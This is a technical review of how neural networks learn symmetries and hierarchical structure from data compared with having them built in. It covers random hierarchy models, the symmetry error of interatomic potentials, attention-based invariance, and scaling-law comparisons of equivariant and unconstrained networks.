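Real symmetries are often slightly broken. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, worked out the consequences for a single linear layer acting on d values arranged in a circle. The correct map is a convolution plus a deviation of size ε that breaks the symmetry under shifts. To a first approximation, a layer's expected squared error is the part of the map that it cannot represent plus σ² times its number of weights divided by n:

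- convolution: ε² + σ²d/n
- fully connected layer: σ²d²/n

The two are equal at n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε². With d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a crossover at 3,300 examples, and in simulations it came at 3,357. When the deviation ε was four times as large, the predicted crossover was 206 examples and the simulated one was 224. Two-layer nonlinear networks also crossed over, between 800 and 3,200 examples for the larger deviation.

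Below the crossover n*, a slightly false assumption is better than none. Above it, the convolution's error levels off at ε² while the fully connected layer keeps improving. This matches the plateau that Sutton describes, but here it exists only because the assumption is false. As ε approaches zero, n* grows without limit, and if the symmetry is exact, the fully connected layer never overtakes the convolution.

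When a symmetry is partly broken, partly sharing weights can work if the deviation from the symmetry has structure of its own. In one test, the target was nearly symmetric under shifts by three places out of twelve, and a layer with exactly that symmetry was best from about 80 to 2,500 examples. If the deviation is in a random direction, partial sharing is never the best choice, because the expected error changes linearly with the number of weights and is therefore lowest with either full sharing or none.

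### The random hierarchy model

Much of the structure in text and images is hierarchical. Letters form words, which form sentences, and edges form eyes, which form faces. A designer can rarely write down the rules, so it matters whether a network can learn them on its own. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied this question using artificial data from their random hierarchy model.

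To generate an example, a program starts with one of n_c class labels. It replaces the label with a group of s symbols, chosen at random from m groups that all stand for that label. It then replaces each of those symbols with one of its own m groups, and so on for L levels. The result is a string of d = s^L symbols, each from a vocabulary of size v. The program draws the replacement rules at random once and uses them for the whole dataset. Groups that stand for the same symbol are synonyms, and no group stands for two different symbols. The network receives the string and has to predict the class.

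Take n_c = v = 16, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. The strings have eight symbols, and the number of possible strings is

n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)) = 16 × 8⁷ ≈ 34 million

Networks with only two layers learned the task only when trained on a substantial share of all possible strings. Deep networks needed about

P* ≈ n_c · m^L = 16 × 8³ = 8,192

Adding a fourth level doubles the length of the strings, raises the deep network's requirement to 65,536, and raises the number of possible strings to 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Because m^L equals d^(ln m/ln s), the deep network's requirement grows as a power of the input length, here the cube, while the shallow network's grows exponentially.

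The difference comes from synonyms, which are pairs of neighbouring symbols that stand for the same symbol. A program could find them by counting how often each pair occurs at a given position in each class. Synonyms occur equally often because the generator chooses between them at random, while pairs that stand for different symbols occur at slightly different rates. A network that treats synonyms alike has in effect replaced each pair with one symbol, halving the string's length. Repeating this L times leads to the label. A shallow network has no intermediate layers in which to do this.

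The same counting explains the formula for P*. Within one class, m^L sequences of choices lead to the mv possible pairs at a given position, so about m^L/(mv) sequences lead to each pair. This number varies between pairs by a relative amount of about one over its square root, and that variation is the signal. In P training examples, a given pair occurs in a given class about P/(n_c·m·v) times, and the relative sampling noise is one over the square root of that count. The signal exceeds the noise once P is larger than n_c·m^L.

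Most of the experiments used convolutional networks whose windows matched the groups in the data. But fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results, so a deep network can learn the task without exponentially many training examples even when locality is not built in. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) calls the advantage of deep networks over shallow ones a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments, and sets out to prove that deep networks can exploit the hierarchy.

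### What generative models learn first

In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on strings from the random hierarchy model, generated 1,024 new strings with each model, and checked which rules the strings obeyed. The models learned the lowest-level rules first. Rules at level ℓ, counted from the bottom, took about v·m^(ℓ+1) examples. In the case above, that is about 8,000 examples for groups of four symbols and 65,000 for whole strings of eight. A model trained on a number of examples between those two writes correct groups of four but combines them in ways the rules don't allow.

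Their network for this test had windows that matched the hierarchy, but they saw the same order of learning in models of real data. A standard transformer trained as a diffusion model on web text produced lists of unrelated words after 10⁸ tokens, plausible short phrases after 10⁹ and longer coherent passages after 10¹⁰. An image model learned textures first, then parts of objects, then whole scenes. These results agree with the theory, though any learner that picks up strong short-range correlations before weak long-range ones would show a similar order.

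*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a sharper test on real text. It measures how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. From these two statistics alone, with no free parameters, it predicts the exponent that describes how fast a language model's error falls with more data. The predictions closely matched the results of GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models trained on two datasets. For these generic models, the structure of the text largely determines the exponent.

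Architecture can still change the exponent. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers and convolutional networks to predict the last symbol of strings from the random hierarchy model. Both learned the hierarchy level by level. With v = 16, m = 8 and s = 2, learning each further level halves the avoidable error. According to the paper's formulas, which fitted the experiments at several settings, each further level needs 8 times as much data in the convolutional network and 64 times as much in the transformer. The convolutional network's exponent is therefore twice the transformer's, and its advantage grows with the amount of data.

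To find the cause, they tested networks with the same local windows but separate weights at each position. These kept pace with the convolutional network for the first two levels and then slowed to the transformer's rate, so most of the gain at higher levels came from sharing weights. The same rules apply everywhere in the string, so a convolution that learns to recognise synonyms in the easiest position can recognise them in all the others.

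The convolutional network's windows, however, lined up exactly with the hidden groups, which nobody can arrange for ordinary text. The transformers also lacked the feed-forward layers that normally follow attention. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026), transformers trained on a different task, filling in masked tokens, reached the better rate without convolution. The size of the transformer's disadvantage evidently depends on the training task or the details of the network.

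*Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) proves that a single class of transformers can adapt to many different hidden trees. The designer has to set the size of the network but doesn't need to know the tree, and the number of examples required is polynomial in the complexity of the hidden structure.

### Predicting latents instead of tokens

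Korchinski and colleagues ask whether a model could learn a hierarchy from far fewer examples if it predicted something other than tokens. Leading language models train on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as a child encounters before reaching adult-level competence.

They explain part of this gap using the hidden symbols, or latents, of the random hierarchy model. To discover that two groups are synonyms, a learner must correlate them with some target. If the target is a token, the path down to it from a high-level group passes through many rules, and each unresolved rule multiplies the number of examples needed by m. But once a model has worked out the latents at one level, it can predict neighbouring latents at that level. The path to the target is then equally short at every level, so learning the whole hierarchy below the top symbol requires about v·m³ examples, whatever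 its depth.

The formulas give these orders of magnitude for n_c = v = 16, m = 8 and s = 2:

| Learner and task | Examples needed | 3 levels (8 symbols) | 4 levels (16 symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, naming the class | A substantial share of n_c·m^(d−1) | 34 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Deep network, naming the class | n_c·m^L | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Deep network, predicting tokens | v·m^(L+1) | 65,536 | 524,288 |
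| Deep network, predicting latents | v·m³ | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Korchinski and colleagues proved the v·m³ result, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that repeatedly groups symbols by their contexts. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. They built a network from a stack of modules, each of which predicts and groups the latents of the module below, and the amount of data it needed grew as m^2.9. They also tested data2vec, an existing method which trains a network to predict, from a partly masked input, the internal activations of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives the whole input. The data it needed grew as m^2.8, while transformers of the same size that predicted masked tokens followed the law for tokens, which requires more data.

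Data2vec achieves this saving without domain knowledge. It has no information about the tree, and the same training target could be used for text, images or sound. It is a better general method of the kind Sutton recommends, and it weakens the case for building in a hierarchy by hand. But data2vec learns internal representations and does not generate samples, and Korchinski and colleagues leave combining it with generative training to future work. Their artificial language also has a fixed tree and no recursion, whereas an English clause can contain another clause.

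### Where depth fails

Deep networks find these hierarchies because every level can be detected in the statistics of small groups of symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues removed this signal by choosing rules under which every group is equally common in every class. The structure of the convolutional networks still matched the hierarchy, but in many cases their accuracy stayed near chance even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible strings. The simplest such rule is parity, which depends on whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A learner that knows every digit but one can still only guess the answer. Deep networks also failed when trained in the "lazy" regime, in which a network does not develop new features.

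An ordinary deep network can therefore learn an unknown hierarchy if the hierarchy's parts carry partial information about the whole. The number of examples it needs grows as a power of the input length, with an exponent that rises with the number of synonyms, though weight sharing or a better training target can reduce that number. Depth doesn't give a network a comparable way to find a rule whose parts are uninformative, and a designer who knows such a rule could remove the need for nearly all the data by building it in. An exact symmetry is a less extreme case. A generic network can learn it from examples that display it, but for a finite group G it may need up to |G| times as much data as a network with the symmetry built in. The experiment on unseen rotations also shows that a generic network may not extend the symmetry to transformations missing from its training data.

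## How a generic network learns a symmetry from examples

The rotations of three-dimensional space form an infinite, continuous group, so no training set can contain them all. A training set doesn't need every rotation, because a slight rotation barely moves a molecule's atoms and so barely changes the output of a smooth function.

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to estimate how many rotated copies of a structure training would need. Interatomic potentials are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The estimate assumes that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and that only atoms within about 4 ångströms of the central one matter. The farthest atom can then lie anywhere on a sphere with an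 area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 square ångströms. About 20,000 patches of 0.1 × 0.1 ångström cover that sphere, so about 20,000 rotated copies would be enough.

The same reasoning gives two copies for inversion, which turns a structure into its mirror image, and about a million for shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide. Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², copies. Designers of modern potentials therefore almost always build in shifts and reordering, while several leave rotation to training. The figure for rotation is crude because it ignores turns about the line to the farthest atom, and counting them would raise it. It also treats each structure separately, although a large dataset contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

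### Splitting the error

Networks are usually taught rotations through data augmentation, which applies a new random rotation to both input and target each time an example is used in training. To check what the network has learned, a researcher can rotate an input x by R, run the network f, and undo the rotation on the output, which gives z_R = R⁻¹f(Rx). If the network is equivariant, z_R is the same for every rotation.

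Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, turn the variation in z_R into a share of the loss. Let y be the target and μ the average of z_R over all rotations. Then

z_R − y = (μ − y) + (z_R − μ)

and squaring both sides gives

‖z_R − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + 2(μ − y)·(z_R − μ) + ‖z_R − μ‖²

Now average over R. The middle term vanishes, because μ − y is the same for every rotation and z_R − μ averages to zero. What remains is

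average of ‖z_R − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + average of ‖z_R − μ‖²

The first term on the right is the error of the rotation-averaged prediction. The second, the symmetry error, is the spread across rotations, and it is zero only if the network is exactly equivariant. This is the bias–variance split that Welling appealed to, with random rotations in place of random training sets.

Suppose there are only two orientations, and the network's predictions for one component of a force, after undoing the rotation, are 1.0 and 1.2. The correct value is 1.0, so the squared errors are 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02. The mean prediction is 1.1, with a squared error of 0.01. Each prediction lies 0.1 from that mean, so the spread is also 0.01. This spread is the symmetry error. It makes up half the loss, and averaging the two predictions would remove it. An equivariant network trained on the same data might do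 better or worse than this average, because it would train differently.

For continuous rotations, a program has to estimate the spread from a sample. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten random rotations per molecule were enough.

### How fast the symmetry error falls

They applied the split to three existing networks, none of which guarantees equivariance. EScAIP predicts the forces on the atoms of small molecules. Proteína generates protein backbones by flow matching. VoxMol removes noise from molecules represented as densities on a three-dimensional grid of cells, or voxels. It has to learn only the quarter-turn rotations that map the grid onto itself. In all three, the symmetry error fell to 2 per cent or less of the loss on new data within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps.

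| Network | Symmetry error early in training | Symmetry error later | Condition number: averaged prediction | Condition number: symmetry error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | 0.1% of loss | Under 0.1% at the end | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Proteína | 2% or less | 0.04% to about 6% after a million steps, depending on noise level | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |
| VoxMol | About 2%, down from 80% | 5–10% after 50,000 steps | 5 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁸ |

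Condition numbers help to explain why the networks learn the symmetry quickly. A condition number is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss surface. When it is large, gradient descent must take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep directions, so it makes slow progress in the shallow ones. Shen and colleagues measured condition numbers after 500 steps, for a subset of each network's weights. The condition number was about 10 to 1,000 times smaller for the symmetry error than for the averaged prediction, so the symmetry is easier to learn.

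EScAIP is a weak test of this because most of the symmetry is already built into its architecture. Its internal features do not change under rotation, and only the last layer breaks equivariance, by using separate weights for the x, y and z components of the force. To restore equivariance, training only has to make these three sets of weights equal. Proteína and VoxMol do not have this built-in symmetry, yet their symmetry errors fell just as quickly.

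The fall in symmetry error depended much more on the number of training steps than on the number of distinct examples. With 225,000 proteins, Proteína reached its lowest error 4 per cent of the way through the first pass, and with only around 200 it did so at about the 53rd pass. Repeated proteins still appear in new orientations. But when EScAIP trained on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, its symmetry error fell at first and then kept rising, which looks like a form of overfitting.

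Proteína's remaining symmetry error is concentrated near the end of generation. It makes up 0.04 per cent of the loss when the input is pure noise, about 6 per cent when it is nine-tenths of the way from noise to protein, and 3 per cent at the last level measured. In VoxMol, the symmetry error's share of the loss rose after its early low because the prediction error kept falling while the symmetry error levelled off, so a small share early in training doesn't guarantee a small share in a more accurate model. Removing all of the symmetry error would still reduce these losses by only a few per cent, and designers have to weigh that gain against the slower computation of equivariant layers.

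### How attention represents rotations, shifts and changes of size

A network's output can be nearly symmetric even when its internal features are not. In VoxMol, the features of two rotated copies of a molecule had an average similarity of 0.64, hardly more than the 0.58 for two different molecules. In small transformers, however, researchers can see how the symmetry arises.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to classify shapes given as point clouds. The network had two blocks, one attention head per block, about 51,000 weights and no positional encodings. Rotating, moving or resizing a shape did not change its class, so the network had to learn invariance to these changes.

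A network can learn most of the symmetry under rotation through its attention scores. The score between points x_i and x_j is the inner product of a query and a key, which are linear functions of the points, so it has the form x_iᵀBx_j for some learned matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them and so doesn't change under rotation or reflection. Training doesn't have to reach this exact form, because the attention weights depend only on differences between the scores in a row. In a network trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention weights for new shapes barely changed when the shapes were rotated.

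Inner products do change when the whole shape moves. Here the trained network behaved as if it were computing relative coordinates. All points put their attention on a single landmark point, which often remained the same one when the shape moved. The attention output then pointed roughly opposite to each point's own vector. A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, through what is called a residual connection, so the result resembles x_i − x_landmark. Moving every point by t leaves that difference alone:

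(x_i + t) − (x_landmark + t) = x_i − x_landmark

Santos-Escriche and colleagues checked this with cut-down networks. A network made entirely of attention layers became both accurate and invariant to shifts only when it had residual connections.

Invariance to size comes mostly from layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the vector also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The residual connection carries the vector past this step without normalising it, so the result still depends on the vector's size. The trained network reduced this dependence by making its attention outputs larger than the vectors it added them to.

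The same parts can produce an equivariant output. A weighted sum of vectors rotates with the vectors if the weights do not change, and attention computes such a sum. Transformers trained to predict the direction perpendicular to a surface had nearly invariant attention weights. There is less evidence for full-sized transformers, and even in the small ones, Santos-Escriche and colleagues observed these patterns but did not alter them in the complete network to test whether the invariance disappears.

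### Which symmetries are easier to learn

With a limited number of transformed copies per shape, the transformer learned some symmetries much more easily than others. From easiest to hardest, the order was:

1. single transformations that preserve angles: shifts, changes of size, and rotations with or without reflections
2. combinations of these
3. transformations that change angles, such as shearing or stretching in one direction.

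Accuracy under angle-changing transformations stayed lower even with many copies, including on a dataset where the transformations did not destroy the answer. That dataset consisted of spheres, rings, double rings, pairs of separate spheres and pairs of linked rings, which remain recognisable by their holes, pieces and links after any amount of shearing. A shear changes inner products, so the network cannot use the method that works for rotation.

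Combinations of symmetries should be easy to learn in principle, since a function that ignores both rotations and shifts also ignores any sequence of them. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest three reasons they are harder in practice. A rotation combined with a shift has six degrees of freedom instead of three, so the same number of copies covers the possibilities more thinly. The same attention layers and residual connections have to meet several requirements at once. Small errors in each learned invariance can also add up. Adding attention heads did not help much.

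This ranking puts shifts among the easiest symmetries to learn, but Bigi and colleagues consider them impractical to learn. The results differ because Bigi and colleagues count the copies needed to cover every position at a fixed resolution, and a network that learns to subtract needs far fewer. A network that has truly learned to subtract should also handle shifts larger than any in training.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested this by training the transformer on rotations up to 90 degrees, shifts up to 1.5 units and enlargements up to 1.5 times, then testing it on rotations of 90 to 180 degrees, shifts of 1.5 to 3 units and enlargements of 1.5 to 2 times. The transformer stayed largely invariant in the new ranges. It did best on size and worst on shifts, so its subtraction was only approximate. It also did worse on shifts than on the other changes when tested on a set of small molecules.

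Architecture made a large difference to these results. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately and adds up the outputs, fell almost to random guessing on the larger shifts. This may help explain why the transformer succeeded when the unconstrained network in the earlier experiment never learned rotations outside its training range. A learned symmetry is more likely to extend to new transformations if the network can easily compute a quantity that the symmetry leaves unchanged.

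### Symmetry inside an atomistic model

A shape's label stays the same when the shape rotates, but atomistic models also have to predict quantities that change with rotation. Physicists sort physical quantities by angular order. An energy has order 0 because rotation leaves it unchanged, and a force has order 1 because it turns like an arrow. Part of the stress in a material has order 2. Higher orders describe finer angular detail.

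Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured how much of each layer's activity belongs to each order in the Point-Edge Transformer (PET). PET predicts properties of molecules and materials from the distances and directions between atoms, and learns rotations from randomly rotated examples. After training, the median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10 per cent for energy, 31 per cent for forces and 26 per cent for stress. These are ratios of unsquared errors. Squaring them gives about 1, 10 and 7 per cent, which can be roughly compared with the shares of loss above.

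With random initial weights, PET's features were mostly of order 0. Its predictions were also mostly of order 0 for about the first 20 passes through the data, whatever the target. Then the order-1 part of the force predictions abruptly became dominant. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only at about pass 200. Throughout training, the internal layers contained many orders that the outputs did not need, and the final layer learned to filter them out.

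Domina and colleagues then chose targets that these features represent poorly. One was a number that changes sign when the molecule is mirrored, as a measure of handedness would. They trained PET on 1,000 slightly distorted copies of one small molecule. It made no progress for about 120 passes through the data, then its error dropped steeply. A network must combine at least three directions to compute such a number, and the relevant features start out so weak that they produce hardly any training signal until they pass a threshold.

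Another target was the order-8 part of the electron density, which describes how a molecule's electrons are distributed in space. Standard PET's prediction error on this target did not fall over 2,000 passes, and the network ended up predicting values near zero. Zero is the same in every orientation, so the symmetry error went down even though the network learned nothing useful. A low symmetry error therefore means little unless the prediction error is also low.

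Domina and colleagues fixed the failure by building in a small amount of structure. They replaced the input directions with spherical harmonics, standard functions of direction sorted by angular order, and left the rest of the network unconstrained. The network learned the target with functions up to order 4 or 8, but still failed with functions up to order 2. In their conclusion, they start from the bitter lesson, to which physics had long seemed an exception, and recommend adding only the minimum structure that a task requires.

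Even that minimum depends on the task. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), PET, with its ordinary inputs, learned electron densities when the target included all orders from 0 upwards instead of one high order alone. Its predictions for the higher orders were still the least symmetric. For orders 3 and 4, even the largest model's symmetry error was at least half the error of its rotation-averaged prediction.

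### What approximate symmetry risks in use

Ordinary test scores can hide a symmetry error. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) found strongly preferred orientations in every benchmark dataset it examined. A network can do well on test examples in those orientations and fail on rotated copies of the same examples.

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, rotated the inputs of 64 pretrained potentials and scored how closely their predictions followed the symmetry, from 0 to 1. Most networks with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, and several that learn it from data scored close to 0. The score falls exponentially with the deviation from symmetry, and a deviation of eight times the test's reference scale gives 0.0003, so a score near 0 can mean either a moderate or a serious error.

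Some potentials build in rotations but not reflections, and several of these failed a separate test. One version of the potential DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 for rotation but 0.04 for reflection. The test used a crystal whose mirror symmetry rules out a certain sideways stress. A network that predicts this stress anyway would slowly skew the crystal in a simulation. Averaging the prediction with the one for the mirror image removes the fault but doubles the computation. Inversion is the easiest symmetry to learn by the number of copies required, but these potentials had not learned it.

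Such errors matter more in some calculations than in others. In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) found that they had negligible consequences in simulations of bulk water, where the model was working within the range of its training data. Errors tied to orientation have a chance to cancel in a liquid because its molecules constantly turn, but they have less chance to cancel in a crystal, which keeps its orientation.

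Bigi and colleagues give the example of titanium in a cubic arrangement that is unstable at low temperature. In an exactly symmetric model, the forces on the atoms cancel, so the atoms stay in place. PET's small asymmetries pushed them into a different, more stable arrangement. That may be a physical improvement, but it would mislead an automatic procedure that expects the original symmetry. The team also let 256,963 crystal structures settle into low-energy positions. When PET calculated forces from the energy, 70 per cent kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 ångström, compared with 16 per cent when it predicted forces directly. With a tolerance of 0.1 ångström, the figures were 88 and 81 per cent, so most of the distortions were tiny. Averaging the direct predictions over rotations and reflections raised the share within 0.01 ångström from 16 to 77 per cent.

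Predicted electronic properties also differ in how much they vary with orientation. In tests by Abbott and colleagues, energies calculated from PET's electron densities hardly varied, but the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is distributed, varied by up to about half the model's total error.

A large symmetry error can also be a sign that the network has not learned a particular kind of input. Abbott and colleagues found that the vibrational spectra PET predicted badly varied much more with the molecule's orientation than those it predicted well. For one molecule, agreement with the reference spectrum ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on its orientation. Averaging over orientations generally did not bring these spectra closer to the reference, so the missing symmetry was probably not the cause of the errors. The failures were concentrated in kinds of molecule that were rare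 in the training data.

Results on fluid flow favour built-in symmetry more. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), convolutional networks with lower symmetry errors also predicted unfamiliar flows better. A network with the symmetry built in beat both a plain network and one trained on rotated copies of the data in three tests of generalisation, though it had only about a tenth as many parameters.

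Users can reduce the symmetry error without retraining. In a simulation of moving atoms, a program can apply a new random rotation before each step so that the errors do not build up in one direction. This adds almost no computation. Averaging over a grid of rotations makes a single prediction more symmetric, but the network must run once for each rotation. Averaging N separately trained networks also works, because their symmetry errors are largely independent. Abbott and colleagues found that the error fell roughly as 1/√N, so four networks halve it with about four times the computation.

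## Whether the advantage of built-in symmetry shrinks with scale

Networks without built-in rotational symmetry learn most of it early in training, but that does not show how much compute they need to match the accuracy of equivariant networks, or how that amount changes as compute budgets grow. If built-in symmetry improves only the prefactor of the scaling law, a generic network with a better exponent can still overtake an equivariant one, but if it improves the exponent, a generic network that starts behind never catches up.

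The main measurements come from networks that predict motion or forces, not from generators. They are still relevant to generators, which use the same kinds of network for a very similar task. A diffusion model for molecules takes in noisy atom positions and returns one vector per atom, and these vectors must rotate with the molecule, as forces do. But a generator's samples also depend on how errors build up over many denoising steps, which prediction tests don't measure.

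### A roughly constant lead in rigid-body motion

In the experiment by Brehmer and colleagues, three to ten rigid objects fall and collide in a simulated scene. The network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments, about 5,500 triangular faces per scene, and predicts the position of every corner at the next moment. The equivariant network, the Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr), has the general layout of a standard transformer but stores part of its features in groups of 16 numbers that can represent positions, directions, shifts and rotations.

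The team varied training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations and tried several network sizes at each budget, with practically unlimited data. The lowest achievable errors followed these laws:

- standard transformer: L = 1.03/C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: L = 0.14/C^0.236

By these fits, the standard transformer's error was 2.3 times that of the equivariant transformer at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.8 times at 10¹⁹. Because error falls slowly with compute, the standard transformer would need 21 times as much compute to match an equivariant network trained with 10¹⁶ operations, and 9 times as much to match one trained with 10¹⁹.

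The central fits therefore suggest that the equivariant transformer's lead shrinks with scale. Setting the two laws equal gives C^0.032 = 1.03/0.14 ≈ 7.4, so the curves cross at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. This figure is useless as a forecast because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain exponents. Their 95 per cent intervals, 0.213 to 0.284 for the standard transformer and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one, overlap almost completely.

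The intervals for the exponents allow the equivariant transformer's advantage to shrink, stay constant or grow. Suppose the standard transformer's error is twice the equivariant one's in the middle of the tested range, as the fits indicate. With exponents of 0.284 for the standard transformer and 0.212 for the equivariant one, the curves would cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. If both exponents were 0.25, the curves would never cross, and with 0.22 and 0.26 the equivariant transformer's lead would grow. The intervals are probably too narrow, because fewer measurements fell inside the predicted bands than should have. The fit also underestimates the error of the largest equivariant networks, so these networks may do worse at higher budgets than it predicts. Brehmer and colleagues describe the advantage as approximately constant over the range they tested.

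The two networks have similar compute exponents because their differences in scaling with data and size nearly cancel. In the law L = A/N^α + B/D^β, the exponent for data, β, is 0.734 for the equivariant transformer and 0.379 for the standard one. The exponent for size, α, is 0.348 and 0.909 respectively. The equivariant network therefore gains more from longer training and less from extra parameters. With ten times the compute, the best equivariant network is about five times as large and trains on twice as many tokens, while the best standard transformer is twice as large and trains on five times as many.

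Brehmer and colleagues offer a possible explanation. GATr can represent free flight and gravity with very few features, so even a small network does well. Reducing the error further requires detecting collisions precisely, and GATr needs many ordinary features to do that, as a standard transformer does.

They also fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. When the training set was small and the networks passed over it thousands of times, the plain transformer fell far behind the equivariant network unless it trained on randomly transformed copies of the examples, in which case it did as well. This augmentation can therefore make up for a shortage of examples. It made no difference when the data was fresh throughout, and the equivariant network kept its advantage when examples were plentiful and compute was the limit.

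### A widening lead on molecular forces

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that the exponents themselves differ. They trained networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using 34 million electrically neutral molecules from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a collection of quantum-mechanical calculations. In the main experiment, they trained each network on each molecule once.

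All four of their networks pass messages between nearby atoms and build in symmetry under shifts and reordering, but they treat rotation differently. The unconstrained network receives the raw vector from one atom to the next. EGNN carries vectors that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC computes its messages from distances and from angles among up to four atoms, which rotation doesn't change. eSEN carries features of higher angular order, up to 4 here.

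Error is proportional to 1/C^γ, so cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/γ) times the compute. The table applies this formula to the fitted exponents, first for the number of operations and then for measured training time on identical hardware.

| Network | Exponent for operations | Increase in operations for a tenth of the error | Exponent for GPU-hours | Increase in GPU-hours for a tenth of the error |
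|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 11 million times | 0.21 | 58,000 times |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 600,000 times | 0.27 | 5,000 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 8,300 times | 0.33 | 1,100 times |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 300 times | 0.45 | 170 times |

The 95 per cent interval for the operation exponent is 0.141 to 0.143 for the unconstrained network and 0.401 to 0.406 for eSEN. These intervals account only for scatter between measurements, and a different design or training method could have given another exponent. By these fits, the unconstrained network's error is 2.4 times eSEN's at 10¹⁶ operations and 6.7 times at 5 × 10¹⁷, near the largest budget for either network.

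The theory of sample complexity does not explain why the measured exponent for data was as high as 0.75 in eSEN when it was 0.31 in the unconstrained network. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem for kernel regression, a continuous symmetry improves the exponent by lowering the dimension of the problem. The molecules here have 27 atoms on average, which gives 81 coordinates. Removing rotation lowers the dimension to 78, which raises the exponent in their formula by less than 4 per cent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh likewise conclude that symmetry may do more than reduce dimension, and they call for a theory of the effect.

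The unconstrained network's remaining symmetry error does not explain the difference either. Averaging its predictions over 32 rotations reduced the loss only slightly and left the exponent for size at 0.28. Most of its error was therefore in the rotation-averaged prediction, as in the networks Shen and colleagues studied.

The detail of the geometric features seems to matter more than exact symmetry. EGNN is exactly equivariant, yet its compute exponent is only 0.03 higher than the unconstrained network's. Raising eSEN's highest angular order from 2 to 4 increased its exponent from 0.35 to 0.40, although both versions are exactly equivariant. The networks also differ in depth and in how many atoms determine each message. The unconstrained network has 5 layers, EGNN and eSEN have 12, and GemNet-OC has 4. The ranking is good evidence that building geometric knowledge into the layers can improve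 an exponent, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the improvement comes from exact equivariance.

Encouraging symmetry through the loss did not have the same effect as building it in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network on each molecule plus five randomly rotated copies, with a penalty for errors on the copies. The data exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.40, but the size exponent fell from 0.28 to 0.25, and the compute exponent barely changed, from 0.142 to 0.147. Each training step took six times as much compute, so the error for the same total compute was about a quarter higher. They tested only this penalty at scale. Another, which measured how the output changes under very small rotations, made training unstable.

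A single pass might put the unconstrained network at a disadvantage, since each molecule appears in only one orientation. The researchers checked this by training on 1 per cent of the molecules for 100 passes. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted without augmentation, but with random rotations its exponent was again 0.14, against 0.38 for eSEN. The gap also persisted on a more varied sample of about four million molecules, including metal complexes and biomolecules, where the exponent was 0.10 for the unconstrained network and 0.30 for eSEN.

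The experiment was small by the standards of the field. Every run had to fit on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. The largest eSEN had 3.7 million parameters, and the largest unconstrained network had 79 million. The unconstrained network was kept at five layers and widened instead, because deeper versions did worse in preliminary tests.

The comparison contains no plain transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried two, with 10 and 38 million parameters, which received raw coordinates and had nothing built in to identify neighbouring atoms. Both stopped improving early in training, while their error was still high.

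### Unconstrained networks that keep up

Several groups report unconstrained networks about as accurate as equivariant ones, and some designers of generators, including those of AlphaFold 3, have given up equivariant layers. This suggests that an exponent of 0.142 does not apply to every unconstrained network. If it did, none could match a good equivariant network with a reasonable amount of compute. Extending the fits implies that the unconstrained network would need roughly 650,000 times the compute to reach eSEN's error at 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

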